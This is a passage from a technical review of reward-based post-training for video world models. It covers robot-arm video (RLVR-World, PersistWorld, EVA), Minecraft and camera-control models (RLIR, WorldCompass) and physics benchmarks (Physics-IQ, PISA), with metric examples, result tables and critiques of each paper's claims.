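The video probably freezes because copied tokens make further copying more likely. If each of a frame's 80 tokens had an independent 20 per cent chance of matching the previous frame, all 80 would practically never match. During training, the model always continues a recorded frame, in which some tokens have changed and others haven't, but during generation it continues its own output. Once it has copied the first dozen tokens, the sequence resembles recordings in which the robot stands still, where the correct continuation is more copying.

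Unlike likelihood training, the reward scores the frozen videos that the model generates. At a repetition rate of 48.6 per cent, a group of 16 videos contains about eight repetitive ones on average. If the recorded arm moved, a video that moves the arm correctly scores better than a frozen one, and GRPO makes the frozen one less likely.

A fidelity reward discourages frozen video only if the model already predicts movement well enough to score better than a still picture. On the sports videos of Mathieu and colleagues, copying the last frame beat every trained network over the whole picture, so the same kind of reward could have encouraged freezing. The robot model receives the arm's commands, and its moving videos were on average closer to the recording than its frozen ones, as the lower MSE after resampling shows.

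### Five rewards and a hundred samples

Wu and colleagues also post-trained five copies of the single-frame model, each with a different metric as its reward: absolute error, MSE, PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS. Each copy generally did best on the metric used as its reward.

Even PSNR and MSE, which rank single frames identically, give GRPO different signals. If four candidates have squared errors in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4 : 8, using negative MSE as the reward gives them advantages of +1.03, +0.65, −0.09 and −1.59. PSNR is logarithmic, so it spaces the same candidates evenly, and their advantages become +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Compared with MSE, PSNR therefore favours the best candidate more strongly, discourages the third much more, and penalises the worst somewhat less.

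In another test, the researchers had each model generate up to 100 predictions of the next frame for every recording and kept the best score. A single prediction from the post-trained model beat the best of five from the original. With 100 predictions, the original model overtook the post-trained one.

One would expect this if post-training narrows the range of predictions. In the earlier example, the drawer opens in 60 per cent of trials. With one attempt, a model that always shows it opening matches the recorded outcome more often than a model that shows it opening 60 per cent of the time. With five attempts, the first model still misses the recorded outcome in 40 per cent of cases, while the second misses it in less than 4 per cent.

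The experiment doesn't show whether the robot model stopped generating outcomes that could really happen or stopped making random errors that occasionally landed near the recording. Wu and colleagues interpret the result as a limitation of current reinforcement learning methods and note a similar finding for language models. For everyday use, the quality of a single attempt matters more than the best of 100, because picking the best requires the recording that the model is supposed to replace.

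### Testing controllers inside the generated films

All the metrics so far compare generated frames with recorded ones. A more practical test is whether a robot controller succeeds about as often in the generated video as on the real robot. Wu and colleagues tested four controllers for the Google robot on opening and closing the top, middle and bottom drawers of a cabinet. Three were versions of the neural network RT-1 from different stages of training, and the fourth was a related network, RT-1-X.

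Each trial began with a real image. The controller chose actions, and the world model generated up to 112 frames in seven-frame predictions, each starting from the last frame of the one before. One person, who did not know which world model or controller had produced each video, then judged from its final frame whether the robot had succeeded. The researchers had first tried two commercial vision-language models as judges, but the models' verdicts changed with small changes in the prompt and were inconsistent about how far open a drawer had to be.

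| Controller | Opening: real | Opening: original model | Opening: RLVR-World | Closing: real | Closing: original model | Closing: RLVR-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, start of training | 0.0% | 4.4% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| RT-1-X | 51.9% | 18.8% | 33.3% | 74.1% | 56.7% | 71.1% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 70.4% | 50.0% | 62.2% | 88.9% | 76.7% | 78.9% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 81.5% | 48.9% | 62.2% | 92.6% | 81.1% | 88.9% |

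Post-training brought the simulated success rate closer to the real one in all eight comparisons, reducing the average gap from about 19 to 11 percentage points. Each simulated rate is based on 90 films, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance, but the consistent direction is some evidence that the improvement is real.

Wu and colleagues also compared their models with SIMPLER, a set of hand-built physics simulations of the same tasks, and concluded that video world models come closer to reality. That is true of RLVR-World, but the original world model's average gap of 19 points is slightly larger than the gap of about 17 for the better of SIMPLER's two versions.

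The weakest controller never closed a drawer on the real robot, but it succeeded in 20.0 per cent of the original model's videos and still in 18.9 per cent after post-training. The reward made the videos more accurate for competent controllers but left most of these false successes in place.

The fault was worse in tasks where the robot had to pick something up, and the researchers left those tasks out of the evaluation. Their world models often showed a successful grasp when the gripper was still some distance from the object. Wu and colleagues blame the training recordings, which come from skilled operators and lack failed grasps. A fidelity reward is unlikely to fix this, because it needs a recording of a failed grasp to penalize a falsely predicted success. The drawer recordings include failures, such as a handle that slips from the gripper.

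This experience supports the researchers' admission that image metrics miss part of what users want. They also note that the model usually stops improving after a few hundred training steps, and that nobody has yet shown whether the gains extend to actions unlike those in the recordings.

### Exposure bias and training on rollouts

RLVR-World's reward covers seven frames, but a simulated robot task may need more than a hundred. A model trained on recorded histories must predict from its own generated frames in use, and this mismatch, which researchers call exposure bias, becomes severe over that length. Bardhan and colleagues show a rollout in which a bowl dissolves into a shapeless blob within seconds.

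Errors can grow so fast because they compound from clip to clip. If each new clip adds one unit of error and carries over 1.2 times the error in its history, the total after 14 clips is 59 units. With a carry-over factor of 0.8, the total is less than 5. Halving the new error in each clip would only bring the first total down to about 30. In such a system, learning to recover from mistakes reduces the total error more than making each mistake somewhat smaller.

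PersistWorld trains a model to recover from its own mistakes. It starts from Ctrl-World, an existing diffusion model that generates five frames at a time for two external cameras and one on the robot's wrist. At each training step, PersistWorld takes one recorded moment and has the model continue it for a random number of clips between zero and nine. It then keeps this video fixed, including any mistakes the model has made, and generates 16 alternative continuations for the same robot movements. It scores each continuation against what the real cameras recorded at that point.

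The comparison is fair because all 16 candidates start from the same damaged prefix and differ only in how they continue it. Late clips in a rollout nearly always score worse than early ones, so comparing clips from different depths would mostly measure depth. The candidates are still scored against the undamaged recording, so if the cup in the prefix has begun to melt, a continuation that restores its shape scores better than one that melts it further.

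The reward combines three fidelity metrics,

$$R = -\mathrm{LPIPS} + \mathrm{SSIM} + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\mathrm{PSNR},$$

each averaged over the five frames and the three cameras. Bardhan and colleagues argue that LPIPS catches distorted structures, SSIM catches local changes, and PSNR catches large-scale drift. The program keeps the five best and five worst candidates in each group and updates the model by contrastive denoising. Most of the network stays frozen. Training changes only the part that encodes the actions and a set of small added matrices. The 6,000 steps took two days on eight high-end GPUs, and most of that cost went into generating rollouts.

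### Results on everyday robot tasks

Bardhan and colleagues trained and tested PersistWorld on DROID, a large collection of recordings of people steering a robot arm through everyday tabletop tasks. In each test, the model received one recorded moment and the robot's movements, then generated 14 consecutive clips, about 11 seconds of video in total. Compared with Ctrl-World, its LPIPS was 14 per cent lower on the external cameras and its SSIM was 9.1 per cent higher on the wrist camera. In direct comparison, PersistWorld's video was closer to the recording for about 98 per cent of the test samples.

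An average over whole frames might still improve because the table and wall got better, even if the cup did not. The researchers therefore used a segmentation program to isolate the robot and the objects it handles, and recalculated the metrics on those pixels alone.

| Part of the picture | Camera | SSIM, before → after | PSNR, before → after (dB) | LPIPS, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | External | 0.84 → 0.86 | 23.02 → 24.42 | 0.081 → 0.070 |
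| Whole frame | Wrist | 0.62 → 0.67 | 17.80 → 19.39 | 0.310 → 0.277 |
| Objects | External | 0.88 → 0.89 | 22.25 → 23.60 | 0.025 → 0.021 |
| Objects | Wrist | 0.73 → 0.76 | 18.52 → 19.87 | 0.088 → 0.078 |
| Robot | External | 0.82 → 0.86 | 17.62 → 19.25 | 0.039 → 0.033 |
| Robot | Wrist | 0.83 → 0.86 | 25.50 → 27.24 | 0.027 → 0.023 |

The improvement extends to the parts of the frame that matter, the objects and the robot. Bardhan and colleagues describe the gains on objects as larger than those on whole frames. This is true of LPIPS on the external cameras, where it fell by 16.3 per cent for objects, but PSNR rose slightly less for objects than for whole frames on both kinds of camera. PSNR rose most on the robot, which makes sense because the model receives the planned positions of the robot's hand but has to infer what happens to the objects.

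Eight experts in computer vision, machine learning and robotics also compared pairs of videos without knowing which model had made them. They chose PersistWorld's 174 times and Ctrl-World's 43 times, a preference rate of 80 per cent, with moderate agreement among raters. They saw the real recording alongside each pair and were asked to prefer the video whose robot and objects stayed truer to it. Their votes confirm that the gain in fidelity is visible, but don't show how people would judge the videos without a recording for comparison.

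Post-training also lowered LPIPS for two other robots. LPIPS fell from 0.168 to 0.131 over ten clips on the Google robot recordings that Wu and colleagues used, and from 0.106 to 0.096 on a collection of recordings called Bridge.

The evidence on controllers is more limited. Bardhan and colleagues compared three controllers on three tasks, with five real attempts and 11 simulated ones for each combination. The correlation between real and simulated progress rose from 0.796 to 0.822, which means little with only nine pairs of numbers. A measure of how badly the simulation misranks the controllers fell from 0.053 to 0.006. Both world models made the tasks look easier than they were.

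In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a controller on 50 generated videos and tested it on picking up blocks on a real table. Its average progress through the task was 0.350 without this training, 0.558 with videos from Ctrl-World and 0.667 with videos from PersistWorld. PersistWorld's advantage over Ctrl-World is encouraging but uncertain, because the test included only five attempts for each of four blocks.

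### How much the reward contributes

PersistWorld trains the model on its own rollouts and uses a reward to rank its continuations. To separate the effects of these two changes, Bardhan and colleagues trained a baseline that also continues from its own flawed history but learns by ordinary regression to reproduce the recorded frames.

Over rollouts of ten clips, the reward-trained model was only slightly better than the regression baseline. PSNR was 25.52 against 25.35 decibels on the external cameras and 20.40 against 20.17 on the wrist camera. LPIPS was 0.116 against 0.119 on the external cameras and the same for both models on the wrist camera. PersistWorld's gain over Ctrl-World in the main test was much larger, at 1.4 decibels or more. Most of that improvement therefore probably comes from training on damaged histories, though the exact share is unclear because the two tests use rollouts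 of different lengths. The reward more clearly speeds up training. After 240 steps, the reward-trained model had already passed the score that the regression baseline reached after 2,400, although a step with 16 candidates takes a lot of computation.

The researchers also varied the reward. The results below are for the wrist camera, where the differences are largest, after the same number of updates.

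| Reward | SSIM | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS only | 0.708 | 19.90 | 0.324 |
| SSIM only | 0.724 | 20.24 | 0.352 |
| PSNR only | 0.716 | 20.45 | 0.354 |
| All three | 0.721 | 20.40 | 0.339 |

As in RLVR-World, training on a metric gave the best score on that metric. Training on the combination came second on all three, so it is a sensible compromise. But all three metrics compare single frames with the same recording, so adding them up protects against weaknesses specific to one metric, not those they all share. With the weights used, PSNR accounts for about half of the total rise in the reward, based on the rounded whole-frame figures from the main test, so simple pixel error still has a large influence.

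PersistWorld did about as well with a fixed prefix of three clips as with a random one, with PSNR within roughly 0.1 decibels. Training on only the two best and two worst of the 16 candidates improved on the default of five best and five worst, but so did training on all 16, so there is no simple explanation of which candidates help training most. Rewarding a single step after the prefix worked better than rewarding three, perhaps because errors that build up over several steps make the score noisier. PersistWorld improves long videos with a reward that covers only a short stretch at the end of a rollout.

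The researchers also tried replacing their reward with HPSv3, a learned judge that scores how well an image matches a text prompt and how much people would like it. Another group had used HPSv3 to post-train a world model for video games. Because the robot model has no text input, the prompt was "Robot arm" followed by the task name. Training with HPSv3 gave an LPIPS of 0.193, worse than the 0.181 from the fidelity reward, and each training iteration took 129 seconds instead of 41.

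The difference in speed is large enough to matter in practice. The difference in quality is harder to interpret because one of the two competing rewards included LPIPS. Bardhan and colleagues' stronger argument is that HPSv3 receives neither the robot's movements nor the recording, so its score can't reflect whether an attractive video shows the right movement. The comparison supports using a fidelity reward to reproduce recorded robot behaviour, but it doesn't show which model's videos people would prefer.

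### When a recording is a fair target

A recording is a fair target when the other possible outcomes would have looked nearly the same. The robot experiments come close to meeting this condition because the world model receives every command, the external cameras stand still so most of the scene remains in view, and the reward covers a second or two of video at a time.

The case for rewarding closeness to a recording weakens as the video gets longer, because small uncertainties add up. A cup that the gripper touches slightly off-centre may turn a little left or right. The two outcomes are almost identical half a second later, but after ten seconds the cup may be upright in one and on its side in the other.

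Recorded actions cause a subtler problem in long videos. The robots' operators could see what was happening, so their later commands depend on how the earlier ones turned out. An operator lifts the arm after the gripper has closed on the cup, and tries again if it has missed. Suppose a generated video shows a miss where the real gripper succeeded. The next recorded commands are to lift and carry the cup, but in the generated video it is still on the table. To get close to the recording again, the video has to show the cup in the gripper. A physically impossible correction then earns a higher reward than a consistent failure. Recordings in which lifting nearly always follows a successful grasp could also teach a model that the command to lift implies a cup in the gripper, which may contribute to the imaginary grasps that Wu and colleagues observed.

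Newly revealed scenery is a problem even over short stretches. *Learning 3D Persistent Embodied World Models* notes that video models often keep no memory of parts of a scene outside the current images. Memory wouldn't help with parts that no camera has shown yet, so the model has to guess them. Suppose that such scenery fills a tenth of a frame, that its brightness has a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the model guesses at random from the right distribution. This adds an expected 0.0125 to the frame's MSE, while the missing drawer handle in the earlier example added about 0.0006. If two candidates' errors on the new scenery differ by just a tenth of that expected amount, the difference is about twice the penalty for losing the handle. Training can therefore reinforce a candidate that loses the handle because it happened to guess the new scenery better.

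PersistWorld's wrist-camera results hint at this. The wrist camera moves with the hand and brings new parts of the scene into view. After post-training, its LPIPS is 0.277, compared with 0.070 for the external cameras. New scenery is only one possible cause, because a small error in the hand's position also shifts the entire wrist image, which fidelity metrics penalize heavily.

Finally, a recording exists only for the actions that somebody took. *WorldCycle*, a paper on reinforcement learning for long video rollouts, points out that an arbitrary sequence of actions has no recorded future to measure drift against. A user who wants to compare three ways of pulling a drawer may have a recording of only one. Game players choose freely and turn towards places they haven't seen. The same closeness reward failed when researchers applied it to Minecraft.

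## Rewarding recoverable actions: inverse rewards in Minecraft

In Minecraft, one command can lead to many acceptable pictures. A player who turns right may face a forest, a lake or a cliff. The view that a world model generates need not match a recording, but it must slide across the screen as it would for a player turning right. *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-Training* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025), from a group at Microsoft Research, bases a reward on this requirement. The method, called RLIR, checks whether a second network can work out from the generated video which keys the player pressed.

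### From video back to key presses

The second network is an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that led from one video frame to the next. Its task is easier than a world model's because it chooses from a short list of actions and can use frames from both before and after the action. RLIR uses an existing inverse dynamics model for Minecraft, trained on 2,000 hours of gameplay. On real videos, this model identifies 90.6 per cent of key presses correctly.

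For each training example, the world model receives a starting frame and a sequence of known actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and generates 24 videos. The inverse dynamics model, which stays fixed, infers actions $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_n$ from each video. The reward is the share that match:

$$R = \frac{\text{number of steps } i \text{ with } \hat a_i = a_i}{n}.$$

Suppose the commands are forward, forward, turn right, attack, attack. The generated video shows the walk, the turn and the first blow against a tree, but the second blow leaves no new cracks in the trunk. The inverse dynamics model infers "attack and step back" for that step. Four of the five inferred actions match the commands, so the reward is 0.8. The formula gives no partial credit for the attack in the last action.

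If four videos made from the same commands receive rewards of 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The video with the missing cracks has an advantage of zero, so training neither encourages its four correct steps nor discourages the wrong one. The formula averages the frames into one number before GRPO uses it, although Ye and colleagues describe their reward as frame-level.

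The missing cracks come from a real test, in which the researchers retouched a single frame to imitate a flaw in a generated video. The inverse dynamics model then wrongly inferred that the player had stepped back. The researchers present this mistake as evidence that the model is sensitive to small visual errors, which it is, at least in this case. But the model penalised the flaw by inferring the wrong action, and a harmless visual difference might cause the same mistake.

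### One command, many valid videos

The reward depends on a video only through the actions inferred from it. If the view turns by the right amount, a video showing a forest gets the same reward as one showing a lake. A reward for closeness to the recording would be higher for whichever scene the recording contains.

The inverse reward also removes the pressure to show only the most common outcome. Suppose a sheep ahead of the player wanders left in 60 per cent of cases and right in the rest. A reward based on absolute error is highest for a model that always sends the sheep left. The inverse reward is the same for both directions, so it gives the model no reason to drop either one, or to keep them in the right proportions. Some scenery may also make movement easier to infer, as textured grass does compared with a plain wall, and training could then wrongly favour that scenery.

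### Three rewards on the same models

Ye and colleagues tested RLIR on MineWorld, a world model that predicts tokens, and NFD, a diffusion world model that generates one frame at a time. For comparison, they post-trained one version of each model with Wu and colleagues' reward, the negative sum of absolute error and LPIPS, and another with VideoAlign, a reward model trained on human preferences.

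In each test, the model received one frame and 15 actions and generated the rest of a 16-frame video. An inverse dynamics model then inferred the actions from the video, and the researchers compared them with the commanded actions using an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of inferred actions that were correct) with recall (the share of commanded actions that were recovered). They averaged the score over action types, so a rare action such as dropping an object counted as much as walking. A network that detects blur, noise and overexposure scored image quality.

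| Model | Reward | Action F1 | FVD (lower is better) | PSNR (dB) | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld, 700 million parameters | None (baseline) | 0.70 | 231 | 15.32 | 0.677 |
| | Absolute error + LPIPS | 0.71 | 228 | 15.47 | 0.673 |
| | VideoAlign | 0.73 | 219 | 15.50 | 0.669 |
| | RLIR | 0.81 | 207 | 15.78 | 0.678 |
| NFD, 774 million parameters | None (baseline) | 0.77 | 184 | 16.95 | 0.692 |
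| | Absolute error + LPIPS | 0.77 | 193 | 17.09 | 0.645 |
| | VideoAlign | 0.76 | 181 | 17.45 | 0.689 |
| | RLIR | 0.83 | 180 | 17.48 | 0.688 |

Recorded gameplay scores 0.87 on the same test, because the inverse dynamics model makes mistakes even on real video. RLIR closed about 65 per cent of the gap to that score for MineWorld and 60 per cent for NFD. Ye and colleagues treat 0.87 as the theoretical limit of their method. It is a limit for faithful videos, but a generated video could in principle score higher by exaggerating the cues that the inverse dynamics model relies on, so a score above 0.87 would be a warning sign.

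Surprisingly, RLIR raised PSNR more than the reward designed for closeness to the recording. One likely reason is that turning the camera by the wrong amount misaligns the entire picture, so correcting the movement brings many pixels closer to the recording.

VideoAlign's results were weak because it scored the videos for visual quality and motion without receiving the player's commands, so it could not detect a smooth turn in the wrong direction. Ye and colleagues instead attribute this to bias and noise in human ratings and the difficulty of seeing small differences in motion.

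### Four explanations for the failure of the pixel reward

The same reward had clearly improved Wu and colleagues' model on robot video. Ye and colleagues give four reasons why it failed in Minecraft.

The first possible explanation is that pre-training had already taught the models to reproduce recorded frames, so a similar reward may have had little left to improve. This is conjecture, and the robot results suggest it is not the full explanation, since the robot model had also learned to predict recorded tokens and still improved within 200 steps.

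The researchers also point out that absolute error and LPIPS average over the whole frame, while an action may affect only a small part of it, such as the player's hand or the block it strikes. The inverse dynamics model can concentrate on those parts. They could have tested this by giving the moving regions more weight in the pixel reward, but they report no such experiment.

The third explanation, that newly revealed areas have no single correct appearance, fits the difference between the two settings well. The MineWorld baseline's PSNR is almost 8 decibels below that of Wu and colleagues' robot model, which corresponds to about six times the squared error. But the two sets of videos differ in many other ways, so separate scores for clips with and without much turning would have been stronger evidence.

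The fourth explanation is reward hacking. The researchers observed that the pixel reward made the videos darker overall, which they attribute to dark clips in the post-training data. This is plausible because predicting the median minimises expected absolute error. Suppose a newly revealed patch is dark, with a brightness of 0.2, in 60 per cent of recordings and bright, at 0.8, in the other 40 per cent. A model that shows dark and bright patches at these rates has an expected error of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.288, while one that always shows a dark patch has an expected error of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

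NFD's scores show the same pattern. With the pixel reward, its PSNR rose by 0.14 decibels, but its FVD worsened from 184 to 193 and its image quality fell from 0.692 to 0.645. This supports the claim that the reward can improve pixel-level closeness while the videos get worse. Showing that dark training clips were the cause would require repeating the training without them. In MineWorld, image quality hardly changed, so darkening alone cannot explain why the reward achieved so little there.

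### Testing RLIR in turn

RLIR's main result has its own circularity, because training rewards videos whose actions an inverse dynamics model can recover, and the F1 score measures how well an inverse dynamics model recovers them. Some of the gain could come from videos that make the actions easier for this kind of model to recover but no clearer to a person.

FVD and PSNR improved in all five models that Ye and colleagues post-trained, which ranged from 300 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Neither metric uses inferred actions, so the gain is unlikely to be purely an artefact. Human raters also preferred the post-trained versions for both action following and visual quality, but this evidence is thin because the study used only 10 videos for each type of model. A model no better than its rival would win at least eight of 10 comparisons about one time in 18.

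The gain also depends heavily on training settings. The 700-million-parameter MineWorld model scored 0.81 without GRPO's penalty for departing from a reference model but only 0.73 with it, the same as with the VideoAlign reward. The smallest MineWorld model improved only with the penalty, scoring 0.77 with it and 0.69 without it, against a baseline of 0.70. The larger NFD model did not improve on its baseline F1 of 0.77 when post-training used 40 denoising steps instead of 10. Ye and colleagues report no similar search for the two competing rewards, so part of RLIR's lead may come from better tuning.

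Changes to a video that leave the inferred actions the same do not affect RLIR's reward. Ye and colleagues consider it a strength that overall brightness has little effect on RLIR, because a model gains no advantage by darkening its frames. But for the same reason, RLIR would not correct a model that already made its videos too dark. It also might not penalise a house that changes colour while the player walks past, or a tree that disappears behind the player's back. The paper's claim of up to 10 per cent better visual quality matches the drop in FVD from 231 to 207, but two of the five models got slightly worse on the image quality score.

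### Camera motion in WorldCompass

Many interactive world models let the user move a camera through a scene instead of controlling a game character. *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the inverse idea to one such model, WorldPlay, which accepts four directions of movement, four of rotation, and combinations of them. *WorldCompass* used a general network that reconstructs the camera's path from video, instead of an inverse dynamics model trained on one game.

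The researchers then converted the reconstructed path into a list of commands, counting a rotation of more than 1 degree between neighbouring frames as a turn. Movement is harder to classify because video from a single camera doesn't reveal absolute scale, so a short step in a small room can look the same as a long one in a hall. They therefore used five thresholds, from 0.01 to 0.05 in the network's own units, and accepted a movement as correct if it matched the command under any of them. The action reward is the average of the rotation and movement accuracies.

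This rule is lenient enough that a drift of 0.015 would match a command to move or a command to stand still, because it counts as movement under the lowest threshold and as standing still under the others. The reward also doesn't measure how far the camera goes, so turns of 2 and 20 degrees both count simply as turns. *WorldCycle* reports that after WorldCompass training, the same command still produced different displacements at different points in a video.

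WorldCompass adds a second reward for visual quality, which averages HPSv3 scores over every fourth frame. At each training step, the model generates 16 candidate versions of one short clip from a shared beginning, as in PersistWorld, and learns from them by contrastive denoising. On combined commands, such as moving forward while turning, the share of correct actions rose from about 20 to 55 per cent. Wang and colleagues say that errors at the lower level mostly come from ignoring a command, while those at the higher level mostly come from reacting late when the command changes.

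They also trained versions with only one of the two rewards. These results are for videos of about 381 frames with combined commands.

| Reward | Correct actions | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 19.7% | −0.33 |
| Action only | 36.4% | −2.67 |
| Visual quality only | 11.5% | 1.01 |
| Both | 54.8% | 0.73 |

When trained with only the quality reward, the model produced attractive videos in which almost nothing moved. Training with only the action reward made it follow commands better than before, but the picture deteriorated badly and training often collapsed. Adding the quality reward to the action reward improved both the picture and action following, perhaps because the camera's path is hard to recover from a damaged picture.

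RLIR used only an action reward and did not cause comparable damage. Its videos were 16 frames long, whereas WorldCompass trained on videos of up to about 256 frames, which gives errors more time to build up. The two also used different networks to recover the actions, and no experiment shows which difference matters more.

When Wang and colleagues rewarded complete long videos instead of single clips, accuracy fell to 12.5 per cent, below the baseline. A video can follow one command and miss the next, and a single average doesn't show which one it followed. GRPO-style training also brought almost no gain in accuracy on combined commands, reaching only 20.0 per cent. The variant tested starts all candidates from the same noise, so they differed in scenery but hardly in camera path, which left little difference in action following to reward.

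*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from a partly overlapping team, tested how well the reconstructed camera path agrees with human judgment. People chose which of two videos followed the commands better, or called a tie. Two path-reconstruction networks agreed with their choices in 70.5 and 68.6 per cent of 760 pairs. On a small subset of paintings and other art images, agreement dropped to 39.3 and 44.3 per cent, close to the one-third expected from random guessing. A reward based on these networks is therefore least reliable for images unlike ordinary footage.

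*WorldReward* also describes strong colour shifts in the later frames of WorldCompass videos. When the researchers replaced both rewards with a learned judge and left the rest of the training unchanged, people preferred the new model's visual quality in 48.9 per cent of judgments and WorldCompass's in 25.2 per cent. The difference in action following was much smaller, at 39.8 against 34.8 per cent. WorldCompass's main weakness was thus visual quality over time, which neither its action reward nor HPSv3's frame-by-frame scores measure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in *WorldCompass* that they kept training short and the learning rate low because more training made long videos deteriorate.

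### Recovered actions in robotics

Robot commands are usually continuous, so exact matches are rare. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) instead gives partial credit to models that propose a robot's movements together with a video of the expected result. An inverse dynamics model infers the movements from the video, and the score is $\exp(-L)$, where $L$ is the average difference between proposed and inferred movements in standardized units. A difference of 0.1 gives a score of 0.90, and a difference of 1 gives 0.37. The method uses the score to compare candidates while the robot is running, without retraining the model.

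Other robot models receive an instruction such as "place the mouse on the pad" and generate a video of the robot carrying it out, so there are no input commands to recover. *EVA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still bases its reward on an inverse dynamics model, which infers the position of every joint over time. The reward penalises jerky motion and speeds or accelerations beyond the robot's limits.

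A joint that moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 at equal time intervals has constant velocity and no smoothness penalty. One that moves through 0, 2, 1, 3 has velocities of 2, −1 and 2, so its acceleration is −3 and then 3, and it receives a penalty. But a joint that stays at 0 also has no penalty, so a motionless robot gets the highest possible reward. The researchers acknowledge that nearly static videos score well.

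In their tests, post-training did not lead to that degenerate solution. In blind human ratings of videos for 210 instructions, the share with a plausible, undistorted robot arm rose from 70.5 to 91.4 per cent. When a simulated robot carried out the inferred movements, its success rate over 21 tasks increased from 45.8 to 52.3 per cent. With a separately trained inverse dynamics model that had played no part in the reward, success still rose by 6.2 percentage points. This check, which RLIR lacks, makes it much less likely that the video model had merely adapted to the quirks of one network.

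The share of videos with plausible contact between robot and objects rose only from 83.3 to 86.2 per cent. The reward covers the arm's motion but not friction, forces or the movement of the objects, so a gripper can pass straight through a cup and still be rewarded for following a smooth path.

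## Rewarding Newton's laws in videos of falling and sliding objects

PISA and NewtonRewards, unlike EVA, try to reward the motion of the objects themselves, starting with things that fall, fly through the air or slide down a ramp. PISA rewards agreement with a physics simulation, while NewtonRewards penalises departures from constant acceleration.

### Realistic videos of impossible events

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tests whether realistic videos are also physically correct. If they were, a separate reward for physics would be unnecessary. The paper's benchmark, Physics-IQ, consists of 66 real experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a rubber duck interrupts a chain of falling dominoes. The researchers filmed each experiment twice from each of three angles, producing 396 eight-second videos.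 A video model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the remaining five. Most models also receive a text description of the scene.

Three of the benchmark's four metrics compare where movement occurs in two videos. A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, then divides the area marked in both videos by the area marked in either. This ratio, called intersection over union (IoU), is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. One version ignores timing, another compares the videos frame by frame, and the third accounts for how much movement occurs at each place. The fourth metric is mean squared error (MSE). Two real takes of the same experiment reach a frame-by-frame IoU of only 0.535, because small differences in friction or force change the outcome. The benchmark therefore scales its combined score so that such pairs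 get 100.

The best of eight models, VideoPoet with three seconds of context, scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most realistic. When a multimodal language model had to pick out the generated video from a pair, it was right 55.6 per cent of the time for Sora, close to guessing, and at least 74.8 per cent of the time for the others. Runway Gen 3 was given a video of a burning match being lowered into water, and in its continuation a candle suddenly appeared and the match lit it. Every frame was sharp and realistic, so a metric that judges single frames would have penalised it little.

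Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. The candle shows that a video can have one without the other, but the statistical evidence is weaker. The correlation across the eight models was −0.46, which is not significant, and without Sora it would be about +0.2. Sora also lost points for cuts and camera movements that the prompt had ruled out, which are failures to follow instructions rather than errors in physics.

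For the published version of the paper, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026) also asked people to choose the more plausible of two slightly blurred videos. People chose a generated video over a real one in only 3 of 200 comparisons. When both videos were generated, they preferred the one from the model with the higher Physics-IQ score in three of four pairings, by up to 22 votes to 3. The models in the fourth pairing had nearly equal scores.

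Newer models have not closed the gap. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) audited the benchmark and found unclear prompts for 69 of its 198 test videos and irrelevant movements in 59. After correcting both, it tested six newer models that start from a single image. They scored between 25.3 and 34.8, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video scoring highest. Sora 2 scored 15.7 with the original prompts and 26.5 with better ones, largely because clearer instructions kept the camera still. A single run of Sora 2 in October 2025 had scored 40.6.

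Models can do much better when they see three seconds of video instead of a single image. Magi-1 scores 56.0 with video and 30.2 with an image, according to a copy of the project's page, *physics IQ benchmark*, with entries up to October 2025. The gap makes sense, because a still image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. These scores come from the original version of the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with the corrected ones.

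### PISA: agreement with a simulated fall

*PISA Experiments* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on one task, in which a video model has to show an object falling from mid-air and hitting the ground or other objects. For testing, the researchers filmed 361 real drops, holding each object up with an invisible wire until the clip began. In many of the videos that existing models generated, the object stayed where it was, and in some it rose.

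The researchers first fine-tuned Open-Sora, an openly available diffusion model, on 5,000 simulated drops of two seconds each. They then tried three rewards. Each uses an existing neural network to extract one aspect of the generated video and compares it with the simulation of the same drop:

- the segmentation reward is the IoU between the falling object's outlines in the two videos;
- the optical flow reward compares how far and in which direction each pixel's content moves between frames;
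- the depth reward compares each pixel's estimated distance from the camera.

For optical flow $V$, the reward is $-|V_{\text{generated}} - V_{\text{simulated}}|$. All three rewards still favor closeness to a reference video, but they ignore much of what a pixel metric measures. A red ball that falls exactly like the simulated blue one would lose little or no flow reward. Because the rewards are differentiable, Li, Michel and colleagues backpropagated them through every denoising step. Bardhan and colleagues considered this procedure too computationally demanding for their robot model.

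The table gives the average distance between the object's centre in the generated video and in the reference, along with the IoU of the two outlines.

| Training | Position error, real drops | IoU, real drops | Position error, new simulated objects | IoU, new simulated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Sora, unchanged | 0.175 | 0.069 | 0.130 | 0.034 |
| Fine-tuned on simulations | 0.076 | 0.139 | 0.028 | 0.129 |
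| + segmentation reward | 0.075 | 0.142 | 0.032 | 0.145 |
| + optical flow reward | 0.067 | 0.136 | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| + depth reward | 0.067 | 0.129 | 0.022 | 0.096 |

Fine-tuning on the simulations brought most of the improvement. The flow and depth rewards lowered the position error on real drops by another 12 per cent. Li, Michel and colleagues present the choice of reward as a way to target a particular aspect of physics, but the table also shows that the flow reward reduced the position error for new simulated objects while cutting the IoU by 45 per cent. This is possible because the position error depends only on the centre of the outline. An object that shrinks to half its width and height around the correct centre has no position error, but its IoU is only 0.25.

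The fine-tuned model also did worse outside its training conditions. When objects started higher up or further from the camera, the average error in landing time rose from 0.091 to 0.187 seconds, or about three frames.

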